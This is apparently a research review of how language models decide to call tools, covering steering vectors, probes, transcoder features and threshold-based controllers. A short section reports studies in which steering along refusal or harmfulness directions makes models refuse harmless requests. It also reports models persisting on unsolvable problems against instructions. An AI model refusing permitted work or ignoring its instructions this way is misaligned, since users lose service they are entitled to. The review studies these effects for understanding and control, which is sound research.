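Each prompt contains a request to work on a piece of code and offers one tool, `write_file`. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the verb. When the request begins "Save the function body in solve.py", the model calls the tool. When it begins "Explore the function body in solve.py", the model replies in text. The pairs use five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). Gong and colleagues used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. They kept only pairs in which the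 verb changed the model's decision, so the experiments can't measure how often changing the verb has this effect.

They then patched one hidden state at a time from the execution version into the analysis version. The state at the verb mattered most in earlier layers, and the state at the pre-generation position mattered most in later ones. Copying the state that enters layer 24 of 36 (counting from 0) at the pre-generation position produced a call on every held-out analysis prompt. This result would be trivial if the state were copied after the last layer, but here the network still had a third of its layers to run.

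A patch copies everything that differs between two prompts. To find what the pairs have in common, the researchers averaged the differences at this layer and position:

μ = mean of (h_execution − h_analysis)

They added μ to the hidden state on analysis prompts and subtracted it on execution prompts. Two scores express the effect as a share of the usual gap in the opening tag's average logit, z:

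sufficiency = (z_analysis, μ added − z_analysis) / (z_execution − z_analysis)

necessity = (z_execution − z_execution, μ subtracted) / (z_execution − z_analysis)

On the held-out pairs, z was 32.28 for execution prompts and 25.11 for analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ raised 25.11 to 32.50, so sufficiency is 7.39/7.17, or 1.03. Subtracting it lowered 32.28 to 24.80, so necessity is 7.48/7.17, or 1.04. Both changes slightly exceed the whole gap, and the decision flipped on every prompt in both directions. ("Necessity" here is a property of the vector and has nothing to do with whether the model needs the tool.)

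In a separate control set, a random vector of the same length at layer 24 removed only 2.3% of calls but created calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts. Some of those prompts must already have been close to producing a call.

### A default towards calling

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold already inclines the model to call, that an analysis verb suppresses this inclination, and that an execution verb such as "write" mostly leaves it unchanged. To test this, they removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability that the reply opens with a call, both for analysis verbs and for five verbs they regard as neutral (consider, handle, take, use and process).

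| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Unrelated text of equal length in place of the tool description | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template alone | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template alone makes a call almost certain, even if the user asks for a discussion and the prompt describes no tool. The tool description makes the decision depend on the request. Removing it raises the probability of a call after an analysis verb from 0.004 to 0.411.

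Without the template, the probability is close to zero. This is partly due to how the researchers measured it, because the template also introduces the tag. A model might still try to call a tool in another format, which the test would miss.

The strength of the default depends on what counts as neutral. On another 300 tasks, the model made a call for 86.7% of requests with a neutral verb, such as "use" or "process", but for only 32.3% of requests that contained the coding task and no verb. Neutral verbs may themselves push the model towards a call, since they still tell it to do something. Execution verbs raised the rate to 100%, so compared with requests that had no verb, they probably do more than preserve a default. Greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls.

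The effect of a verb also depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call on 4% of requests when the tool was `write_file` and on all of them when it was `submit_review`. "Write" led to a call on 100% of requests with `write_file` and 34% with `submit_review`. So the model seems to respond to whether the request fits the tool, and the list of "analysis verbs" is specific to a tool that writes files.

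### Features that suppress the call

The gap between the two kinds of prompt, measured along μ, stays near zero for the first fifteen layers and grows steeply in layers 20 to 23. Multilayer perceptrons contribute 78% of the growth in those four layers, and attention heads contribute 22%.

To break down what the perceptrons add, Gong and colleagues used transcoders, networks that approximate a perceptron's output as a sum of features. Each feature has an activation that depends on the input and a fixed direction that it adds to the hidden state. Its contribution to the gap is

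(mean activation on execution prompts − mean activation on analysis prompts) × (its direction · μ/|μ|)

Suppose a feature has an average activation of 1 on execution prompts and 5 on analysis prompts, and its direction has a component of −0.5 along μ. The feature adds (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = 2 to the gap between the two kinds of prompt, mainly by pushing analysis prompts away from a call.

Ignoring signs, features more active on analysis prompts contributed 9.5 in total, and features more active on execution prompts contributed 4.8. The analysis features therefore account for about two thirds of the combined contribution, and most of their share comes from layer 23. One feature in that layer points towards words like "none" and "nothing", and the prompts that activate it most contain "discuss" and "explore".

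The researchers then switched off five features that pushed strongly against a call, out of 655,360 in the four layers. The call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead switched off randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5%. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls, although removing them closed only 9% of the gap along μ.

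Such a small shift can have this large an effect if analysis prompts lie just on the "no call" side of the boundary, and another experiment suggests that they do. Gong and colleagues replaced the perceptron outputs of execution prompts in layers 20 to 23 with those of the matching analysis prompts. This moved the hidden state about three quarters of the way to the analysis side along μ, yet 93% of the prompts still produced a call. When they changed only the position along μ, 58% did. The model therefore still makes calls across much of the range between the two groups, as expected if calling were the default.

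### From the hidden state to the opening tag

Later layers turn this state into a high score for the tag. Gong and colleagues measured how much each attention head from layer 25 onwards adds directly to the tag's logit. Three heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, added much more on execution prompts, where they also attended more to the format template and less to the role instructions. Adding μ at layer 24 affected these heads almost the same way as changing the verb. It raised one head's contribution from 11.1 to 24.4, compared with 24.6 on execution prompts.

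A head that adds a lot directly to the model's output may still have little influence by itself. Copying one such head's activity from execution prompts into analysis prompts raised the call rate only from 3.6% to 8.5%. Doing the same with a head in layer 25 that adds almost nothing directly raised the rate to 40.4%, so that head must act through later layers.

In layer 34, one transcoder feature responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions and makes the opening tag more likely. Setting this feature to its activation from execution prompts produced calls on 37.0% of analysis prompts, nearly as many as replacing the perceptron's entire output (41.0%). The same change to an unrelated feature produced calls on 6.5%.

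The vector is compact, but the computation around it uses many connections between components. Gong and colleagues had to keep 100,000 of these connections to reproduce 81% of the difference between "write" and "discuss".

### Other tools, conversations and models

These results all come from coding prompts with one tool. The researchers next applied the same vector to web search, database queries and email, adjusting its length for each. The vector created or removed calls on all 100 test pairs in each domain.

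A harder test used the long telecom conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Subtracting μ suppressed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B was about to make, and adding μ turned 70.0% of its text turns into calls. Random vectors of the same length suppressed 1.5% of the calls and turned no text turns into calls. The vector also worked on requests without an imperative verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting μ removed 93.1% of the calls on 160 such requests that normally led to one.

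Gong and colleagues repeated the work on six more models, using a new vector for each. The last column shows the ratio of the contribution from features more active on analysis prompts to the contribution from features more active on execution prompts.

| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity | τ²-Bench calls removed (%) | τ²-Bench text turns changed to calls (%) | Calls removed, no cue verb (%) | Feature ratio |
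|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 93.1 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 100.0 | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 95.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 | 2.11 |

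The ratio is above 1 in every model, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B, which supports the suppression account. The vectors transfer less consistently. Granite's vector flipped only 43% of decisions on web search, databases and email, and removed 35.5% of calls on requests without a cue verb. At 1.5 times the length, it removed 88.5% of those calls, compared with 27.5% for a random vector of the same length. Qwen3.5-4B's vector came from telecom conversations like those it was tested on, yet it turned only 7.5% of text turns into calls.

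These figures count the first output token. An induced call could still name the wrong tool or contain useless arguments.

### What the verb pairs leave out

The verb pairs change what the user asks for while keeping the model's knowledge the same. Qwen3-8B can write the function equally well in both versions of a prompt, but any model would need the tool to save it to a file and wouldn't need the tool to discuss it. The vector μ is therefore a call direction, and these experiments don't connect it with the model's chance of failing without help. Gong and colleagues label some of the suppressing features "non-necessity", but those features respond to requests to discuss code rather than to tasks the model can handle alone.

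In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a call direction without verb pairs. They ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model would open a call, then subtracted the mean hidden state of the lowest-ranked group from that of the highest-ranked. Adding twice this vector raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, and subtracting the same amount lowered the rate to zero.

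Chen and colleagues' results on factual questions bear more directly on whether the call depends on what the model knows. Without steering, Qwen3-4B was about equally likely to search for famous and obscure subjects. Positive steering added searches mostly for obscure ones. The steering was the same for every question, so something else in the hidden state must make steering more likely to trigger a search when the subject is obscure. This could reflect a missing fact or only an unfamiliar name. Chen and colleagues used the subject's Wikipedia page views as a proxy for the model's knowledge, which can't distinguish between the two.

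The direction may also account for only part of the decision. When the researchers fixed every question's position along it at three standard deviations above the average, Gemma 4 E4B always made a call, but Qwen3-4B made one only 16% of the time. They suggest that fixing the position removes differences between questions that matter to the decision. Alternatively, three standard deviations may be a smaller change than adding twice the vector.

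*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu et al., 2026) examines whether different tools share a direction in the hidden states. The models wrote each step under a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". For each tool, the researchers subtracted the hidden state at its heading from the one at "Reasoning". The resulting vectors for code, search and asking the user had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The paper concludes that the tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

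These similarities are hard to interpret because all the vectors start from a "Reasoning" state. Even if the states at the four headings were equally long and at right angles to one another, any two of the vectors would have a similarity of 0.5 just because they share that starting point.

The same paper shows more clearly on Llama-3.1-70B that the best direction for predicting a choice is not always the best one for changing it. A probe separated "Code" from "Reasoning" headings with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along the probe's direction still left 1.24 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.24 when steering with the plain difference of means.

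### Choosing among tools

Once a model has opened a call, it has to name a tool. Wu and colleagues, whose readings of the needed tool were no better than a sentence encoder's, also tested whether they could change the tool the model names. They ended each prompt with the opening of a call, so the next thing the model wrote was a tool's name. They steered with the same kind of average hidden state that they had used to read the needed tool, here over two example requests per tool. They call it the tool vector, t. To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they changed the hidden state at the last prompt token once, at the last layer:

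h ← h + α(t_b − t_a), with α = 0.7

With 15 tools there are 210 ordered pairs. Across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model write the target's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. Wu and colleagues reported 93% to 100% for models of this size in an earlier abstract, but they count only complete names in the revised paper.

Much of the remaining failure occurs because four of the tool names begin with "get", and last-layer steering can't switch between them. At most 165 of the 210 switches are therefore possible, and steering achieved 161 to 163 in the three best models.

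When steering switches the tool name, the model usually writes arguments that suit the new name. When the researchers steered a request for Apple's stock price towards `search`, Gemma 3 4B replaced the ticker "AAPL" with the query "Apple stock price". The new call can also ignore the request. Steering "Set alarm for 7am" towards the stock tool produced a call for Apple's share price. Writing the target tool's name into the prompt had much the same effect on the arguments, so the arguments seem to follow from the name.

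Steering fails on some near-synonyms. It never switched `send_email` to `send_message` in any of the three models tested. Wu and colleagues point out that the two tool vectors are nearly parallel, which leaves little difference to steer with. But the names also share a first word, which might be enough to explain the failure. Similarity does matter on MetaTool, where each request comes with ten similar tools. Steering switched 64% to 68% of calls overall. The rate was 47% to 57% for the most similar third of pairs and 67% to 84% for the least similar third.

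### More than raising a word's score

Steering at the last layer might work only because it raises the score of the target tool's name. To test this, Wu and colleagues built an output direction from the rows of the final scoring matrix for the two tools' first tokens, and compared it with the steering direction at the same length. They also tested the steering direction with the part along the output direction removed. For this comparison, they renamed the tools so that every name began with a different token. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs switched.

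| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output direction | Steering direction without its output part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 37 | 101 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 (last) | 187 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 | 123 | 69 | 103 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 35 (last) | 188 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 9 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 (last) | 165 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, the steering direction's effect comes entirely from its component along the output direction. In the middle layers, steering switches more pairs, and removing that component reduces the effect only slightly. The middle layers must therefore contain information about the choice of tool that is not yet a preference for a particular word. The earlier abstract's conclusion that the effect lay almost entirely along the output direction is right only near the end of the network.

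The researchers picked the middle layers in the table because the steering direction had its largest lead there, but the direction still led when they repeated the test on other requests. Patching also suggests that the model uses this direction when it runs normally. At layers where copying the whole difference between two requests worked, copying only the part along this direction had 30% to 84% of the full effect.

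### A warning when two tools score alike

Tool vectors can also help predict when the model will name the wrong tool. Before the model writes a tool's name, Wu and colleagues compare the request's hidden state with every tool vector and take the gap between the two highest cosine similarities. The model is more likely to name the wrong tool when this gap is small. For example, a mistake is more likely if the top two similarities are 0.95 and 0.94, a gap of 0.01, than if they are 0.95 and 0.80, a gap of 0.15.

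The table gives AUROCs for predicting wrong tool names on BFCL. The two alternatives use the model's output probabilities. One compares the first tokens of the two leading candidates, and the other compares complete names.

| Model | Wrong calls | Tool-vector gap | First-token margin | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
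| Qwen3-4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap clearly beats the first-token margin on every model except Qwen3-4B. There were so few errors that the differences between the gap and the full-name margin could be due to chance, but the gap is faster to compute. It takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, while scoring every full name takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt.

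A small gap indicates that a call is risky, but the closest tool vector is not a reliable replacement for the model's own choice. When Wu and colleagues substituted it in twenty simulated airline tasks, the change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 points across five models. They counted only calls that named the wrong tool as errors, so they did not test whether a small gap also indicates that the model should not have made a call at all.

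## When the need is registered but no matching call follows

Qwen3-8B's hidden states predict fairly well which sums it will get wrong. Yet the model often calls a calculator for sums it can do, and sometimes doesn't call one for sums it can't. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". They argue that models mostly register correctly whether they need a tool, but then fail to make the matching decision.

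In *ASA*, Wang and colleagues report that probes identified requests needing a tool almost perfectly, while the models made no call on over 80% of those requests. Sun and colleagues describe a similar gap in overcalling, which they conclude comes from a failure to use information already in the model rather than from missing information. A third possibility is that the hidden states contain the information but it has no connection to the decision.

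### The argument and its evidence

Cheng and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. A probe can read the need for a tool from the hidden states.
2. A probe can also read whether the model will call.
3. Where the model chooses its next token, the two probes' directions are nearly at right angles.
4. In most mismatches, the necessity probe is right and the call is wrong.

The evidence for the first premise is strong on arithmetic and weaker on TruthfulQA. To test the second, Cheng and colleagues trained an action probe the same way as the necessity probe, but with labels for whether the model called a tool. In Llama-3.1-70B, the action probe had an MCC of at least 0.4 at 99% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 90% on TruthfulQA. The necessity probe reached that level at 86% of positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA.

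They also steered two smaller models along the action probe's direction, using only requests where the model's decision to call or not had not matched the need. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected at least 98% of both unneeded and missed calls on each dataset. In Qwen3-8B, it corrected 94% to 100%, except for missed searches on TruthfulQA, where it corrected 66%. They chose the steering strength after trying several and report no comparison with random vectors, but steering along this direction clearly can change the decision.

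The third premise compares the weights of the two probes, w_c for necessity ("cognition") and w_a for action:

cosine = (w_c · w_a) / (|w_c| |w_a|)

In the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the cosine was fairly high across many layers and tokens, but it fell close to zero in the late layers at the last prompt token, which produce the first output token. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

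For the fourth premise, Cheng and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no values for each request: whether the model needed the tool, whether the necessity probe gave "needed" at the last layer of the last prompt token, and whether the model called it.

| Probe matches need? | Call matches probe? | Call matches need? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No error |
| No | Yes | No | Failure to register the need |
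| Yes | No | No | Knowing-doing gap |
| No | No | Yes | Two errors that cancel |

Cheng and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On both datasets, the knowing-doing gap was by far the largest group of errors. Many of these requests had probe outputs close to 0 or 1, so they conclude that uncertainty about the need doesn't cause the mismatch.

### What the tracing measures

This scheme counts a mismatch as a knowing-doing gap whenever the probe was right. With a perfect probe, every mismatch would therefore count as one, regardless of how the model reached its decision.

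A probe with no information about need can still attribute most mismatches to a knowing-doing gap. Suppose a probe gave "not needed" for every arithmetic problem. Qwen3-8B's overcalls, 38.2% of all problems, would count as a knowing-doing gap, and its undercalls, 3.5%, would count as failures to register the need. The gap would then account for 92% of mismatches. The same probe would not produce this result for Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly undercalls on arithmetic, so that model's actual probe must contribute some information about need.

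The tracing may also include requests from the probe's training data, and a probe with thousands of weights makes few mistakes on those. Results on held-out requests are more reliable. Cheng and colleagues replaced the model's decision with the probe's, and the mismatches that remained give the probe's own error rate. Even if all of those errors fell on requests where the model's call was also wrong, the probe would still have been right about the other requests the model got wrong. The last column gives this minimum, assuming the tracing used the same probe.

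| Model and task | Model's mismatches (%) | Probe's errors (%) | Minimum share of mismatches where the probe was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 19.9 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 15.9 | 45 |

The fourth premise therefore holds on arithmetic. It probably holds on TruthfulQA too, since the probe's errors are unlikely to fall only on mismatches, but these figures don't guarantee it. The Qwen3-8B probe is also not very informative on TruthfulQA, where it is wrong 20% of the time, compared with about 26% for always predicting "not needed".

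The finding about confident probes is weaker than it looks. Multiplying all of a probe's weights and its bias by 10 changes none of its decisions but raises an output from 0.62 to 0.99. Training tends to enlarge the weights this way when the probe can separate its training examples completely. In that case, an output near 1 may reflect how long training ran more than how clearly the model represents the need.

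### Information the model may not use

A necessity probe could correctly predict that a tool is needed by using cues, such as the length of a sum, that play no part in the model's decision to call one.

Sun and colleagues present the Llama models as their most striking evidence that a model's hidden states can encode a need for a tool that the model doesn't act on. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to reason about tools before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% and it made almost no valid calls, yet a probe could still predict its need for a tool with an AUROC above 0.9. But the model often wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce the call. This failure to carry out a stated plan doesn't show that the hidden signal influenced the plan.

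The best evidence against this objection comes from changing the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wang and colleagues took the mean hidden state for requests that need a tool and subtracted the mean for requests that don't, which gave them a need direction. Adding this direction at a middle layer raised the logits of tokens that signal a call by 0.84 on average, and subtracting it lowered them by 0.94. A random direction changed them by only 0.05. The later layers therefore respond to the need direction, although the probability of those tokens changed by only about five percentage points.

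However, those labels were the same for every model, so the effect may come from the kind of request rather than the model's chance of failing. Steering along Cheng and colleagues' necessity direction would be a closer test. They ruled it out because they saw no output to measure, but the call itself is an output. If steering left calls unchanged, that would support a disconnection between the registered need and the call, and if calls increased, the connection would at least partly work.

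### Right angles and correlated outputs

A cosine of zero between two probes doesn't make their outputs independent. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the necessity probe reads only the first, with w_c = (1, 0), and the action probe reads only the second, with w_a = (0, 1). Both have a bias of zero, so a positive number means "yes". Six requests have these hidden states:

(3, 3), (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2), (−2, −1), (−3, −3)

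The probes are at right angles, yet they agree on all six requests. Before the sigmoid, their outputs have a correlation of 0.93, because the two numbers in the hidden state rise and fall together. In general,

covariance of the outputs = w_cᵀ Σ w_a

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their entries vary together. The cosine leaves Σ out. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a proof that a right angle between two such vectors gives no information about whether their outputs are statistically independent.

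Directions at right angles can also affect each other as the network runs. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports two such directions that both controlled refusals. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

Low cosines are also common in a space with many dimensions. Two random vectors with 8,192 entries, the size of Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states, typically have a cosine of about plus or minus 0.01. Probes trained on a few hundred examples are also noisy, so even two necessity probes trained on different halves of the same data might have a low cosine. Cheng and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would provide a baseline for judging how low a cosine is.

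The last layer is a special case because only a rescaling step and the final scoring matrix follow it. Moving the hidden state along w_c there can't change the call if w_c is at right angles to the direction that scores the call. But the requests that need a tool may differ from the others in directions besides w_c. In the example, the average hidden state is (2, 2) for requests that need a tool and (−2, −2) for the others. The difference points along (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the action probe.

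A stronger reply compares each model's needs directly with its calls, using Cheng and colleagues' published counts. Across the eight combinations of model and task, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the two ranges from −0.07 to 0.23. Calls therefore follow need only weakly, if at all, whatever the angle between the probes.

### A default can produce mismatches

The prompt scaffold gives a model a default tendency to call, as Gong and colleagues showed by removing parts of it. A default that is too strong could produce mismatches even if information about need reaches the decision intact. Suppose the score for calling is

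score = default + need signal

where the signal is 1 if the model needs the tool and −1 if it doesn't, and the model calls when the score is positive. With a default of 0, every call matches the need. With a default of 2, the scores are 3 and 1, so the model always calls. The need signal still changes the score by the same amount, but never by enough to stop a call.

Qwen3-8B somewhat fits this pattern on arithmetic. It called the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed it and 45% of those where it didn't, and nearly all its mismatches were unnecessary calls. Lowering its default tendency to call might fix many of them without making its calls depend more on need.

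A fixed default can't explain the other results so easily. If the need signal is reliable, a default that is too high causes only overcalls, and one that is too low causes only undercalls. Most of the models made many mistakes of both kinds on the same task, with the same tool and instructions. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator less often when it needed it than when it didn't, which a shift in the default can't cause. A more direct test would measure the AUROC of P(call) for predicting need, which would be high if only the default were wrong. Cheng and colleagues plot P(call) against the probe's output but don't report this AUROC.

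The decision might also depend on how well the request fits the tool, rather than on need. Gong and colleagues found that the tool's description makes the tendency to call depend on the wording of the request, which is consistent with this explanation. Any sum fits a calculator, for example, even if the model can do it unaided. If calls depend mainly on fit, the model isn't failing to turn need into action, because need has little influence on the decision.

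### Harmful requests that a model accepts

Cheng and colleagues point to similar splits outside tool use. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that sometimes accept harmful instructions and refuse harmless ones. It compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few chat-template tokens later.

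Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states for harmful requests it accepted were closer to those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. The hidden states therefore mostly reflected harmfulness at the first position and what the model would do at the second. Cheng and colleagues took their tracing measurements at the end of the prompt, where these results suggest that information about the coming action dominates.

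Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the model whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

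This experiment gives harmfulness the kind of observable output that Cheng and colleagues say is missing for tool need. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the result for the refusal direction. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that "No" is an answer here and not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work superficially, by directly eliciting words that express refusal. If it makes "No" more likely in this way, an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same.

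A version of this experiment for tools could steer the model along the necessity direction and ask whether it can solve the problem alone. The result would be harder to interpret, because models' answers to such questions are a poor guide to their actual need even without steering. Harmfulness is also a property of the request, whereas the need for a tool depends on the model, so Zhao and colleagues' result is closer to Wang and colleagues' fixed labels than to Cheng and colleagues' labels. *HARC* (2026) builds on the split between harmfulness and refusal and tries to make models safer by coupling the two directions.

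### Problems that a model keeps trying to solve

The other parallel concerns problems that a model can't solve. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, gave about 120 competition maths problems to four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Linear classifiers on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before any reasoning, separated the problems each model would solve from those it wouldn't with 97% to 99% accuracy. Yet the models never declined a problem, even when the system prompt told them to admit that some were too hard. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, at least 97% of their failed attempts ran out of tokens.

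Zhang and colleagues tested whether simpler information could explain the accuracy. Classifiers given only the contest a problem came from scored 63% to 67%, and classifiers given features such as length and notation scored 56% to 72%. These controls are useful but don't capture how hard the mathematics is, so the hidden states might represent a problem's general difficulty and nothing specific to the model. Solved problems near the classifier's boundary took the model 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as other solved problems, which is consistent with the hidden states representing either general difficulty or something specific to the model.

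The accuracy also dropped on a narrower range of problems, to between 70% and 89% within GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Classifiers trained on a much harder exam flagged at least 90% of the GSM8K problems that each model failed, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many solvable problems these classifiers also flagged.

Cheng and colleagues cite this work as showing that models can "internally recognize their inability". Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe the signals as "predictive correlates" of failure and accept that these may partly reflect difficulty.

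The models' written reasoning also contained signs of failure. When phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure" outnumbered confident ones towards the end, the final answer was always wrong. The researchers chose the phrases partly for how well they predicted mistakes, which helps explain the perfect score. Still, in these cases the model had written down its uncertainty and could use that text when choosing what to write next, but it still went on to give an answer.

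However, carrying on isn't necessarily a mistake. Zhang and colleagues labelled a problem unsolvable because one attempt at it had failed, and nobody could have known for certain beforehand that it would. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and isn't penalized for extra tokens, it does better to try than to give up.

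## Using the hidden signal to control tool calls

A system that relies on a probe needs a threshold above which the probe's output justifies a call, and a way to make the model act on the decision. Researchers have tried starting the model's reply with a sentence that fits the decision, forcing or blocking the token that opens a call, and steering the hidden states.

### Where to set the threshold

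Let r be the probe's estimate of the chance that the model fails without the tool, and e the chance that it fails even with the tool. With L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a call, the earlier rule for when calling pays becomes

r > c/L + e

Suppose a call costs 1 cent, a wrong answer costs 10 cents, and the model is still wrong 9% of the time with the tool. The call breaks even when the model's probability of being wrong without the tool is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. At that point, either choice costs 1.9 cents on average. If a wrong answer costs $1 instead, the break-even probability falls to 0.10. One cent is a realistic order of magnitude for a search. Wu and colleagues paid $0.94 for web search when GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of 500 entity questions, or about 0.6 cents for each question it searched on.

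This rule requires r to be calibrated, so that about a fifth of requests with an r of 0.2 fail. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how requests are ranked. Under a fixed budget of K calls, the ranking is enough, because the system can give the calls to the K requests with the highest r. Wu and colleagues did this with small neural networks that predicted need from hidden states, and average scores under a budget improved across six open-weight models. The baseline was weak, because it kept the first K calls the model chose to make.

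The rule also uses the same e for every request, although a tool helps more with some requests than with others. Wu and colleagues trained other estimators to predict whether a call would improve the answer, but they were unreliable. Such an estimator would have to predict how the tool behaves as well as what the model can do alone.

### Pricing a call the model has already drafted

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to the later decision of whether to run a call the model has already written. A wrong call can do more harm than a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to remove a single file, and the model drafts a command that wipes the whole file system.

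The method applies the logit lens to each intermediate layer to get a rough early version of the tool call, then measures how similar each version is to the final call. A small classifier takes these similarities and the probability of the call's tokens and estimates p, the chance that the call is correct.

The decision depends on the value of four outcomes: running a correct call (tp), running a wrong one (fp), holding back a wrong one (tn) and holding back a correct one (fn). Running the call is worth p·tp + (1 − p)·fp on average, and holding it back is worth p·fn + (1 − p)·tn. The two are equal at

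τ = (tn − fp) / [(tp − fn) + (tn − fp)]

Subramani and colleagues set tp to 1 and both tn and fn to 0, leaving only the penalty for a wrong call to choose. If the penalty equals the gain from a correct call, τ is 0.5, and if it is nine times as large, τ is 0.9. A call with a p of 0.8 has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 in the second, so the system should run it only in the first. Their measure, expected tool-calling utility, is the average value per request under this rule. A system that never runs a call scores 0.

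They tested three Llama models on 750 requests that each needed one of 50 tools. For Llama-3-8B, when the penalty for a wrong call was only a ninth of the reward for a correct one, every method scored about 0.35, because running nearly every call was close to the best policy. When the penalty equaled the reward, the best version of their method scored 0.100, compared with 0.033 for the better of two baselines that recalibrated the token probabilities alone. When the penalty was nine times the reward, it scored 0.024, while acting on the raw token probabilities lost 0.323 per request. For tools left out of training, their method no longer beat the recalibrated baselines.

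All these requests needed a tool, so the measure doesn't cover requests the model could have answered without one. The formula still applies if the "positive" cases are requests that need the tool. Calling the tool then has value −(c + eL) whether or not it was needed, skipping an unneeded call has value 0, and skipping a needed one has value −L. Substituting these values gives τ = c/L + e, the threshold derived above.

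### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues built a controller called Probe&Prefill on the probe they had trained on each model's own failures. It takes three steps:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the system copies the hidden states at the last token. This needs no extra run of the model.
2. The probe turns them into a score, which the system compares with a threshold τ. The copying and the probe together take less than a millisecond.
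3. Below τ, the system starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there.

A higher τ therefore means fewer calls, though the paper mistakenly describes the opposite in one place. The table compares results at τ = 0.5 with those from an ordinary prompt on the 2,250 single-step tasks in When2Tool.

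| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill (%) | Calls, ordinary prompt | Calls, Probe&Prefill | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | 88.3 | 2,709 | 2,128 | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 88.5 | 2,118 | 1,309 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 92.4 | 2,211 | 1,227 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | 90.1 | 2,404 | 1,155 | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 69.7 | 3,708 | 2,381 | −36% |
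| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 88.3 | 4,377 | 2,871 | −34% |

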